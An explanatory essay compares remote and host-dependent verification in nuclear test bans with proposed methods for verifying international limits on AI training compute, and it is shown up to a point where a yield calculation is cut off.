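# Remote Monitoring Without Consent and Verification That Needs the Host: Nuclear Test Bans and AI Computing Compared

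## What does it mean to verify an agreement with or without the host's cooperation?

States that agree to limit a weapon or a technology usually want to check that the other parties comply. How much they can check from home depends on what signs of the limited activity are detectable from abroad. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and seismometers in other countries record the shaking without the testing government's consent. A training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, takes place on racks of chips inside a building. The building may look like an ordinary warehouse from outside, and a foreign government may find nothing to record that indicates what the chips are computing.

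Researchers have drafted several international agreements to limit AI development, though none is in force. The drafts take many of their verification methods from nuclear arms control. Only some of those methods work without the cooperation of the state being monitored.

### Terms from arms control

The host is the state on whose territory the limited activity takes place. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes verification as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying with an agreement. Monitoring is the part of that process in which satellites, sensors or visitors collect data. Analysts then sort the data and compare sources, and political leaders decide whether the findings amount to a violation. The Congressional Research Service calls verification "almost always a matter of judgment", because treaty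 wording can be vague and some uncertainty remains after the analysis. In the past, the United States has accepted a treaty as verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond, which is a lower standard than detecting every violation.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose a similar standard for AI in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. A method should be very likely to warn of a violation before the violator gains a meaningful advantage.

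National technical means are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites, radar and seismometers, which it uses without entering the monitored state. The United States and Russia would run theirs even without a treaty, because the same data serve ordinary intelligence work. On-site inspections exist only under a treaty, and the Soviet Union objected to them for much of the Cold War. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the agreements the superpowers reached in the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering.

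A declaration is the host's own statement of what it has, where it is and what it is for. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that even false declarations help, because a detailed lie is easier to expose than a vague one. If Russia reports how many long-range missiles it keeps at each base, a visit to a single base can prove the report wrong. If it reported only a national total, inspectors would need to know about most of the bases to disprove it.

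An inspection is a visit by foreign or international officials, usually to a site the host has declared. In a challenge inspection, the officials visit a suspect site at another party's request, outside the routine schedule.

### Terms from AI computing

AI chips are processors that carry out very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A data center is a building that houses, powers and cools computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "cluster" for the computing equipment and "data center" for the facility around it. The distinction matters because a state could hide a cluster inside a known data center.

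During a training run the chips work through a large body of data and adjust a model's internal numbers step by step. Developing a model near the frontier occupies thousands of chips for months. The usual measure of the work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one elementary piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at roughly $10^{25}$ FLOP. The total for a run is

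$$C = N \times r \times u \times t$$

where *N* is the number of chips, *r* the top speed of each chip in FLOP per second, *u* the fraction of that speed which the chips reach in practice, and *t* the running time. Halve the number of chips and double the time, and the total stays the same (if *u* does). So a limit on total FLOP does not correspond to a building of any particular size. The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare differ on this point: some cap only the total, and some cap the speed of a facility as well.

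An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. The unit lets analysts compare facilities that use different chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts around the clock, while 100 fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary-looking cooling units outside.

### Degrees of dependence on the host

If a host state stops cooperating, what the other parties can still verify depends on where their instruments are and who controls them.

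Sensors outside the host's territory, such as a seismometer in a neighboring country, keep recording without the host's cooperation. The host can still try to evade them by making the signal smaller or harder to recognize, but it cannot switch them off.

**A treaty can also protect the same sensors with a non-interference pledge.** In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defenses, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and the 2010 New START treaty contain similar clauses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty, borrows the ABM wording. These clauses prohibit actions such as jamming a satellite or draping nets over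 mobile missiles. If a host abandons the pledge, the satellite can still take pictures, though they may be worse.

**Instruments that the host accommodates.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, puts tamper-indicating seals on containers and video cameras in storage areas. If the seals and recordings show that nobody touched the material, inspectors can keep relying on their last count. The agency owns the equipment, but it is in the host's building, so the host can disconnect it or keep the agency's technicians out.

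**Declarations and visits.** Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their long-range nuclear forces, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. A host can end this by withholding its data and refusing to admit inspectors.

An AI chip inside the host's equipment could prove roughly where it is by answering signed messages from servers at known locations, since the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, see this as a possible substitute for physical access to the chips. They say its main weakness is that anyone who extracts the chip's secret signing key can fake its location.

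A chip device's place on this scale is debatable. It doesn't require an inspector to cross a border, so a government might well accept it more readily than visits. But it runs on the host's electricity, replies over the host's network and sits where the host's engineers can take it apart. A seismometer outside the host country has none of these problems. Whether monitoring survives a breakdown in relations seems to depend more on who controls the equipment than on whether a foreign inspector is present.

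### Wasil and colleagues' three categories

Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods for verifying AI agreements by whose consent each one needs. Their categories correspond roughly to the degrees of dependence, as follows.

| Category | Methods | Whose agreement it needs | Degree of dependence on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | In principle, nobody's | Sensors outside the territory, with or without a non-interference pledge |
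| Access-dependent methods | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers | The host's | Declarations and visits; instruments that the host accommodates |
| Hardware-dependent methods | Chip location tracking, chip-based reporting | Major chip makers and the states they operate in | Devices inside the host's equipment |

The top row fits least well. Wasil and colleagues define remote sensing to include aircraft as well as satellites, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that aircraft need access to the host's airspace, which the host can deny. Koopmanschap and Barten also list power monitoring as a method that needs the electricity utility's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues mean espionage or devices that measure activity on the grid, so the two papers partly use the same name for different things. Still, a treaty drafter who assumes that "national technical means" will provide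 electricity records without the host's help is probably mistaken.

Whistleblowers are also an odd case. Unlike inspectors, they don't need the host's permission, but they live under its laws and police. Wasil and colleagues concede that a determined government could stop employees from contacting a verifier, and they suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy. Those interviews would need access, which moves the method down a row. Customs data are harder for the host to block, at least where it imports its chips, because the exporting country keeps its own records.

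The bottom row involves two separate kinds of consent, one to installing the mechanism and one to leaving it in working order. Chip makers have to build the mechanism in, and most host states do not make advanced chips, so a host may receive chips with a reporting function it never agreed to. Once the host has the chips, though, the mechanism may keep working only if the host does not tamper with it.

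### Finding the undeclared and confirming the declared

Verifying an agreement involves finding what the host has not declared and confirming that the host uses what it has declared as stated. Baker and colleagues base their whole framework on these two tasks. They reason that if every declared large-scale use of AI chips follows the rules, and there are no undeclared large-scale uses, then all large-scale use follows the rules.

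They divide each task further. A declaration can be false, or it can be true and describe something forbidden, as when a developer openly reports a model that never had a required safety test. Undeclared use can take place in a hidden cluster, or on chips that inspectors already know about, during hours that the operator leaves out of its reports. This last possibility is easy to overlook, and finding every data center in a country would not rule it out.

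Finding a hidden facility and determining what a facility is used for call for different evidence, so a method can be good at one and useless for the other. To find a hidden facility, a verifier needs a method that covers a lot of territory and picks up some outward sign, such as a large cooling plant that a satellite can photograph. The photograph may show where a data center is and suggest how big it is, but not whether the chips are training a forbidden model or serving a bank. Baker and colleagues call the step from locating a data center to determining its use "a large leap".

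Inspectors can learn a great deal about a data center they visit, but almost nothing about one they haven't been told about. Even at a declared site, counting chips establishes computing capacity but not how the chips were used in the past. Wasil and colleagues think that data center inspections could catch an unauthorized training run only if the chips kept some form of activity log.

Baker describes how the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Outsiders discovered the secret programs, or the governments gave them up, before any produced a weapon, but inspections at declared sites did not catch them. For AI agreements, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls undeclared facilities "dark compute" and treats detecting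 them as a critical challenge.

Strength at one task does not make up for weakness at the other. Suppose a system of checks would expose a false declaration nine times in ten and a hidden data center two times in ten. A government that had thought about how to cheat would build the hidden data center, so the chance of catching it would be two in ten. Baker and colleagues make this argument in general form, but note that it ignores cost and the possibility that a cheat spreads small violations over several places.

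A complete ban on nuclear tests largely avoids this problem. It permits no nuclear explosions, so there are none to declare and no stated purpose to confirm. Analysts only have to establish that an event was a nuclear explosion to prove a violation. The older US-Soviet treaty that banned only tests above a certain size was harder to verify in this respect, because the parties also had to estimate how large each explosion was. Most proposed AI agreements are more like the older treaty, because they would leave a great deal of computing legal. Locating a data center would do very little to establish whether it violated the agreement until somebody found out what it was being used for.

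## How is a nuclear test detected from outside the country that carries it out?

A nuclear explosion of one kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, releases about four trillion joules in less than a millionth of a second. Even if a government sets off the explosion deep underground, it can't fully contain that energy, and vibration, sound or radioactive gas crosses the border. This makes it possible to monitor a test ban from abroad.

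The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the main international network for recording these signals, although the treaty is not yet in force. CTBTO (2026) counts 307 working facilities out of a planned 337. They use seismic, infrasound, hydroacoustic and radionuclide technologies.

### Waves through rock, air and sea

An underground blast vaporizes the rock next to the device and crushes the rock beyond that. Farther out the rock only flexes, and the flexing spreads as seismic waves. P waves travel fastest, at roughly 6 to 8 kilometers per second, and squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel. S waves shake the rock from side to side and arrive later. A station 700 kilometers away records the first P wave after about a minute and a half.

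The ground is always moving slightly, so detection starts with separating signals from this background noise. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform* (Kitov, 2026) describes the procedure. Software at the data center compares the average ground motion in a short time window with the average in a longer one, and registers a signal when the ratio exceeds a threshold. Many stations are arrays of sensors spread over a few kilometers. Combining 16 sensors improves sensitivity fourfold in theory, and somewhat less in practice. The software then searches for a single place and time that would explain the signals at several stations, and analysts review the resulting list of events.

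Most of those events are earthquakes. According to Science News, 1,200 to 2,200 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or larger occur in a typical year, and smaller ones are far more common. To separate explosions from earthquakes, seismologists compare the strength of the P and S waves. An explosion pushes outward on the rock in every direction, which favors P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which makes strong S waves. Kitov and Rozhkov (2017), in *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks using the P/S*, tried this on six North Korean nuclear tests and six aftershocks of the last two. The aftershocks' P/S ratios lay 20 or more standard deviations from the average for the explosions, so the chance of confusing the two was negligible. They caution that the result may not apply to natural earthquakes in the area.

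Seismic waves can show within hours that something exploded, and roughly where and how strongly, but a chemical explosion of the same energy would make much the same waves.

Infrasound is sound too low for people to hear. A test in the atmosphere produces a lot of it, and even an underground test produces a little, because the ground above the blast heaves. Layers of the upper atmosphere bend the sound back toward the ground, so sensitive barometers can detect it thousands of kilometers away. It travels 1,000 kilometers in about an hour. Meteors and volcanoes also produce infrasound, and infrasound alone doesn't show whether a blast was nuclear or chemical.

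Water carries sound even better. In much of the ocean, sound travels more slowly at a depth of around a kilometer than in the water above or below. This layer traps sound and carries it across whole ocean basins with little loss, so a handful of stations can cover most of the world's seas. Sound travels 1,000 kilometers through the water in about 11 minutes. An underwater explosion also leaves a bubble of gas that swells and collapses several times, producing regular pulses that help analysts rule out an earthquake.

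### Xenon and fallout

Only radioactive products can show that a blast was nuclear. When uranium or plutonium atoms split, some of the fragments become radioactive forms of xenon. Xenon is a noble gas, so it doesn't bind to rock and can seep up through cracks for days or weeks after an underground test. A test in the open air also scatters radioactive particles, which stations catch on filters.

A xenon station draws in air for many hours, separates the xenon and measures its radiation. Meteorologists then run weather models backward to work out where the air came from. Nuclear reactors and plants that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts compare the proportions of the different isotopes to tell these sources from a test. Xenon-133, the most useful isotope, loses half its activity about every five days, so a slow leak or a long journey can leave too little to measure. Even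 when enough remains, the proof arrives days or weeks after the seismic alarm.

### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate a test's yield, the energy it released, from the strength of its P waves:

$$m_b = a + b \log_{10} Y$$

Here $m_b$ is the body-wave magnitude, which rises by one for every tenfold increase in wave amplitude, and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the rock. For the hard rock of the Soviet test site at Shagan River in Kazakhstan, *Seismic yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at the Shagan River test site* (Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine, 1992) gives *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75.

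The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a one-kiloton test in such rock has a magnitude of 4.45. The test-ban organization says that its network can identify events consistent with nuclear tests from about 500 tonnes of TNT upward. That corresponds to

$$4.45 + 0.75 \times \log_{10} 0.5 \approx 4.22$$

so a one-kiloton test clears the threshold, though not by much. The network does better than its designers planned. During the treaty talks a British minister told Parliament, according to Hansard (1995), that the negotiators were looking at systems that would detect, identify and locate explosions of one kiloton or more.

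A single threshold can mislead, because an event can be detected at a lower magnitude than is needed to identify it. For Lop Nor, China's test site, Small Wars Journal (2026) gives a detection threshold of magnitude 3.4, or 10 to 50 tonnes; the formula with the Shagan River constants gives about 40 tonnes. Kitov estimates that the network's catalog for the wider region is complete only above magnitude 4.0, about 250 tonnes by the same formula. Below that, the network records some events and misses others. All these conversions apply the formula to yields below one kiloton, where it is less certain.

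Analysts can detect smaller explosions by comparing new recordings with those of a known event from almost the same place. Kitov says that this technique, waveform cross-correlation, can cut the detection threshold by a factor of ten. It suits old test sites well because recordings of past tests serve as templates. *Lop Nor Revisited* (Waldhauser, Schaff and colleagues, 2004), for example, gives precise locations for 19 Chinese underground tests from 1976 to 1996. Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimate that templates could reveal explosions of a few tonnes or less at known sites (cited in Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

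### Muffling the blast in a cavity

A tester can weaken the seismic waves by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. The hot gas expands before it reaches the cavity wall, so it presses on the rock less hard. The rock flexes and springs back instead of being crushed, and much less energy goes into seismic waves.

The 2012 National Academies report on the test ban, as Liang summarizes it, gives a reduction in measured yield by a factor of 70 as the highest on record. It came from a salt dome. In harder rock the report expected a factor of 20 to 40. Kitov adds that long, tunnel-like cavities, which would be easier to dig than a sphere, achieved factors of about 5 to 10 with chemical explosives. For a one-kiloton test the formula then gives:

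| Setting of the one-kiloton test | Apparent yield | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly in hard rock | 1,000 tonnes | 4.45 |
| Tunnel, factor 5 to 10 | 100 to 200 tonnes | 3.70 to 3.93 |
| Large cavity in hard rock, factor 20 to 40 | 25 to 50 tonnes | 3.25 to 3.47 |
| Large cavity in salt, factor 70 | 14 tonnes | 3.07 |
| *For comparison: the network's published threshold* | *500 tonnes* | *4.22* |

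Seismologists often define the factor as a reduction in wave amplitude instead. On that definition, a factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by 1.85, to 2.60. Under either definition, the muffled test falls far below the published threshold, as it would even in a tunnel.

Muffling a test in an underground cavity requires digging out a lot of rock and hiding it from satellites. Kitov puts the cavity for one kiloton at about 20 meters in radius, which means removing some 33,500 cubic meters of rock, and the volume grows in proportion to the yield. Muffling the blast also doesn't stop xenon from leaking. Kitov warns that gas can escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that no seismometer detected. Thick salt seals far better, but China's past tests at Lop Nor took place in granite and other rock. The tester also has to trust the muffling to work as calculated on the first attempt, without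 knowing how good the other side's instruments are.

According to the National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a 2002 study concluded that a tester could not confidently hide an explosion larger than one or two kilotons. Smaller explosions still have military uses. Liang reports the 2012 committee's view that tests under 100 tonnes could help with safety checks and simple low-yield designs, and that tests between 100 tonnes and one kiloton could help a country improve its weapon designs.

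Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025) describes research in which shaking from an earthquake could also mask a buried explosion of 1.7 tonnes. To hide a test this way, a government would have to keep a device ready and wait for a suitable earthquake nearby, which does not sound practical for a test program.

### North Korea's six tests

North Korea is the only country known to have tested since 1998, and its tests are the main record of how the network performs. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) note in *Nuclear Testing* that the network detected all six. *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021) lists the tests with the magnitudes that the organization's data center assigned. The xenon findings come from the organization's announcements and, for 2017, from South Korea's nuclear safety commission.

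| Date | Magnitude | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|
| October 9, 2006 | 4.1 | Found in northern Canada about two weeks later |
| May 25, 2009 | 4.5 | None found |
| February 12, 2013 | 4.9 | Found in Japan 55 days later |
| January 6, 2016 | 4.8 | No clear finding |
| September 9, 2016 | 5.1 | No clear finding |
| September 3, 2017 | 6.1 | South Korea reported traces |

More stations detected the tests as the blasts and the network grew larger. Twenty-two stations recorded the first test in 2006. The count rose to 61 in 2009, to 94 seismic and two infrasound stations in 2013, and to more than 100 in 2017.

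North Korea's 2006 test was small. Its magnitude of 4.08 implies a yield of about 320 tonnes using the Shagan River constants, though these may not suit Korean rock or the depth of the test. American intelligence put the yield at less than a kiloton. So the network can record tests near or below its published threshold. The United States had proof of the test before the network did, from air samples it collected two days after the blast.

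Xenon has been detected less consistently. The 2009 test was larger than the first, but no station found any gas from it, presumably because the rock above the device kept the gas in. In 2013 the gas took so long to emerge that less than a thousandth of the original xenon-133 was left when the Japanese station found it. The absence of xenon therefore doesn't prove that a government hasn't tested.

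North Korea also announced every one of these tests, so nobody had to prove that the 2009 explosion was nuclear. The record is strong evidence that the network detects tests of this size, but weaker evidence that its data could prove to a sceptical audience that a secret test had taken place.

Weaker signals at the same site have already raised that difficulty. Most of the later aftershocks are below magnitude 3, and only two stations, in South Korea and eastern Russia, can record them. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation after the announced underground nuclear* (2021) considers whether several events that routine processing had missed could be very small nuclear tests, muffled ones or chemical explosions. It recommends comparing the events' P and S waves and notes that data from closer stations would help.

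### The signal of June 22, 2020

A 2026 accusation against China relied on an even weaker signal. In *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, DiNanno (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on February 6 that China had carried out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and had used decoupling to conceal such activities. He said that China had also been preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, but he offered no measurements to support his claims.

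The same day, the test-ban organization replied that its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the date of the alleged test (Osugi, 2026, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*). China's ambassador in Vienna cited this reply as a refutation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

On February 17 Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan about 720 kilometers from Lop Nor had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test and urges* (2026) reports that six days later in Geneva he called it, a little more cautiously, a "probable explosion".

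On February 17, the organization issued a second statement saying that its network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC on the day in question. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the data alone did not allow a confident judgment about their cause. Osugi finds it unclear why the organization had not mentioned them earlier. The two statements are compatible, though, because a network can record a faint tremor without having any evidence that it resembles a nuclear test. China's ambassador drew a stronger conclusion from the first statement than it supported.

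Magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes with the Shagan River constants, and NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, estimated 3 to 15 tonnes. If the device sat in a cavity in granite with a decoupling factor of 20 to 40, its true yield would have been roughly 110 to 220 tonnes, so the American account is physically possible. But in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), the nuclear analyst Christopher Wright says that a chemical explosion of a few tons could also have caused the shaking, and that nothing in the published signal is unique to an explosion of any kind.

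NORSAR's own analysis points weakly toward an explosion. According to Liang, NORSAR found strong P waves relative to S waves, as an explosion would produce, but warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it. An earthquake sends out S waves unevenly, and a lone station may lie in a direction where they are weak. Analysts could check for this if they had several stations around the source. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

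The location is uncertain too. The organization's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometers apart, and Osugi notes that they are well over 100 kilometers from the test site. If accurate, the coordinates would count against a test at Lop Nor, and against the idea that the second event was the cavity collapsing after the first. But NORSAR said the available data could not fix the position precisely, so the coordinates may not be strong evidence against either.

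The Americans may also have been looking at more than one event. In a post reproduced in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, the seismologist Steven Gibbons describes another signal in the recording that Yeaw presented. It came from a similar direction, about 10 seconds before the signal that the Americans had lined up with their comparison earthquakes. Gibbons had not yet drawn a conclusion from it.

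Kitov searched the network's raw data for June 21 to 23 by cross-correlation and found 30 small events in the region, 12 of them on June 22. Most fell during the working day and in places with a history of activity, which suggested mining and other industry. The organization's reviewed catalog left out all but one of the 30. That one came at 10:38 UTC, more than an hour after the disputed signal at 09:18, and at magnitude 3.87 Kitov considered it too strong to be the alleged test. He does not match any of the 30 to the disputed signal, and his automatic detections still need an analyst's review.

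The 2020 signal was much harder to interpret than a later event in the same area, whose waves were over 100 times as large. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) examined this magnitude 4.8 tremor close to the test site and found that its waves looked more like those of past earthquakes than those of past nuclear tests.

Nobody has announced finding radioactive material from the alleged test. American aircraft could in principle have sampled the air near China in 2020, and the US government may hold intelligence that it hasn't released, but the published evidence is seismic. The accusation could be true, but that evidence doesn't prove it. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that China's own dense network of seismometers surely has data that could help. The treaty would also let inspectors visit the site of a suspected test,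 but only once it is in force.

On September 30, 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground in an experiment meant to help it detect low-yield nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of a decoupled test. Better recordings of muffled blasts may help analysts tell an explosion from an earthquake. They won't show whether the explosive was nuclear, and any xenon-133 released in June 2020 decayed years ago.

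## How much cooperation does test-ban monitoring need after all?

Stations in other countries recorded North Korea's six tests without its consent, but a test ban still needs some cooperation. Many of the stations in the international network are in the states they monitor, and the Cold War negotiators who tried to ban testing argued mostly about events that seismometers had recorded but analysts could not explain.

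### National networks and the international one

A national network needs no cooperation from the state that carries out the test. Ringdal and Fyen (1988) compiled a list of 94 presumed nuclear explosions at the Soviet site at Shagan River between 1965 and September 1988, and studied them with seismic arrays in Norway and West Germany. The arrays needed the consent of those two countries but not of the Soviet Union.

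The International Monitoring System, which CTBTO coordinates from Vienna, works differently. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives its planned size as 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. At the end of 2025 it stood as follows:

| Type of facility | Planned | Certified as operational |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | 110 |
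| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | 14 |
| **Total** | **337** | **307** |

Only one new station gained certification that year, an infrasound station in China, 29 years after the treaty opened for signature.

Under the treaty, the Vienna staff supervise the network, but the host states own and operate the stations (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). Each station sends its data over a secure network to a data center, which makes them available to all member states (CTBTO, 2025). The treaty also provides for authenticating the data, which should make them hard to forge, but a host can still stop sending them.

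Stations also wear out. The CTBTO gave more than 130 of them maintenance or technical support in 2025 and delivered 350 shipments to 63 host countries. Formal agreements exempt this equipment from customs duties, but only 50 of the 89 hosts have signed one, and 42 of those are in force. A host could therefore make a station fail without switching it off, by leaving a replacement detector in a customs warehouse.

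A government's cooperation hardly matters for detecting a large test on its territory. If it shut down every station there, the waves would still reach stations elsewhere. Cooperation could matter a good deal for a small test, because only the nearest stations may pick up a faint signal or a thin plume of gas, and some of those may belong to the suspected government.

### Russia's silent stations in 2019

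On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear corporation Rosatom. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that analysts at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies judged that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that four stations of the international monitoring network detected an event that coincided with the explosion.

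Then several of the Russian stations that might have shown what had leaked stopped sending data. Dubna and Kirov, the two nearest the explosion, stopped on August 10, according to The Independent. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) reports that two more stopped after August 13, and University of Vienna (2019) names these as Bilibino and Zalesovo. Webb gives a slightly different count, with only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations sending data by August 13, which would mean five had stopped. Two had resumed by August 20. Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues".

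Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) questioned whether so many detectors would fail together by chance. If each of the seven stations is out of order 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of finding four or more down on a given day is about 1 in 5,000. That calculation doesn't hold if the stations shared a faulty link, but a shared fault would probably have cut them off at the same time rather than days apart. Meduza adds that Russia's Defense Ministry operates the stations and also carried out the missile test. The evidence for a deliberate shutdown is circumstantial but looks fairly strong.

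Nyonoksa was not a nuclear test, so the missing station data did not conceal a breach of a test ban. The data might have revealed the mix of isotopes, which could have helped foreign analysts work out what kind of weapon had exploded. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the organization's mandate did not cover weapons development, and he called the transmission of data "strictly voluntary". He had a point about the treaty, because its duty to supply station data does not bind anyone until the treaty enters into force. A host's separate agreement with the organization may still impose duties.

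Norway's radiation authority, which needed no data from Russia, found traces of radioactive iodine near the border in the following days. It could not say whether they came from the accident.

### The argument over inspections before the 1963 treaty

In 1958 President Eisenhower convened a conference of experts to assess whether a complete test ban could work. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, the experts concluded that a network of international stations could verify a ban, with an international organization to carry out inspections if needed. The governments then argued about the inspections for years.

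An official history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) sets out the disagreement. The United States believed that seismic signals alone would leave a significant number of underground events that could be either earthquakes or explosions. It wanted the right to inspect a fixed number of them each year. The Soviet Union replied that each side's own seismometers were enough. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* and Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, give the numbers that the two sides put forward between 1960 and early 1963:

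| Date | Inspections a year the US wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

In November 1961 the Soviet government said the West wanted inspections only to send in "NATO spies". When Khrushchev renewed his offer a year later, he told Kennedy that he still thought inspections unnecessary and was accepting a few only for the sake of an agreement. He believed an American negotiator had mentioned two to four inspections as acceptable, but the negotiator insisted that the only figure he had given was eight to ten.

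Each inspection would have been a large operation, so the gap between three and seven was bigger than it looks. The U.S. State Department's *Todis 806 to Geneva, February 18* sent the American delegation terms under which Washington and London would choose which event in the Soviet Union to inspect. They would lead a team of 20, of whom 14 would be American or British. The team could search up to 500 square kilometers for six weeks, partly from low-flying helicopters, and might then drill for months. The Soviet Union could exclude a sensitive defense building, but it is still easy to see why Soviet officials thought of espionage.

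The proposed schedule was also slow. The Americans and British could take up to 60 days to submit their seismic data. The Soviet Union then had seven days to add information, the Americans and British had seven more to decide, and the Soviet Union had another five to say how it would receive the team. The process could take 79 days in total, by which time less than a ten-thousandth of the xenon-133 from a test would remain.

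Washington wanted automatic seismic stations inside the Soviet Union as well, with sealed recorders that foreigners would collect up to eight times a year. Khrushchev offered three, but Kennedy complained that all three sites lay outside the main earthquake zones. A station near Kamchatka or Tashkent would be more useful, because it could show that many suspicious events were ordinary earthquakes. Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations. By April 1963, the two sides could not agree even on what to negotiate first, according to a joint letter from Kennedy and the British prime minister Harold Macmillan in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Khrushchev wanted to settle the number of inspections before the procedures, and the Western leaders wanted the reverse.

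The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Because it allowed underground tests, it needed no inspectors or foreign stations. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency later described this approach as a ban on "all tests that we could unilaterally detect". Testing continued underground, with an estimated 1,377 explosions worldwide between 1964 and 1996. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer of two or three inspections once the treaty was signed.

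Several nonaligned countries suggested extending the same idea below ground by banning tests above seismic magnitude 4.75 (about 2.5 kilotons on the Shagan River formula). In 1965 the American agency drafted a version with the limit at 4.5, and estimated that about nine events a year above it would remain unidentified. It also drafted a complete ban without an inspection quota, under which a state could demand an inspection and leave the treaty if the other side refused. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were unconvinced by a small quota of inspections, because the tests that worried them would be "undetected and unknown" and nobody would have grounds to request a visit. That objection still seems right, since inspectors are little use unless somebody has noticed an event for them to help explain.

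### Measuring Soviet tests against a 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. The Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the delegations left the number blank in their draft for the two leaders to fill in at their summit. A test of that size is 300 times the network's present threshold, so no one doubted that foreign seismometers would detect it, but it was difficult to tell 150 kilotons from 200.

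American seismologists had learned to convert magnitude into yield from tests in Nevada, where they knew the true yields. The rock deep beneath Nevada is relatively hot and absorbs a good part of the P waves. Beneath Shagan River the rock is older and colder, and it lets more of the wave energy through. The same explosion therefore looks bigger from abroad if it takes place at Shagan River, by roughly 0.35 units of magnitude. On the formula for that site, a test exactly at the limit has a magnitude of

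$$4.45 + 0.75 \times \log_{10} 150 \approx 6.08$$

An analyst who lowered the constant by 0.35 to suit Nevada, and kept the same slope, would turn this magnitude back into a yield of

$$Y = 10^{(6.08 - 4.10)/0.75} \approx 440 \text{ kilotons}$$

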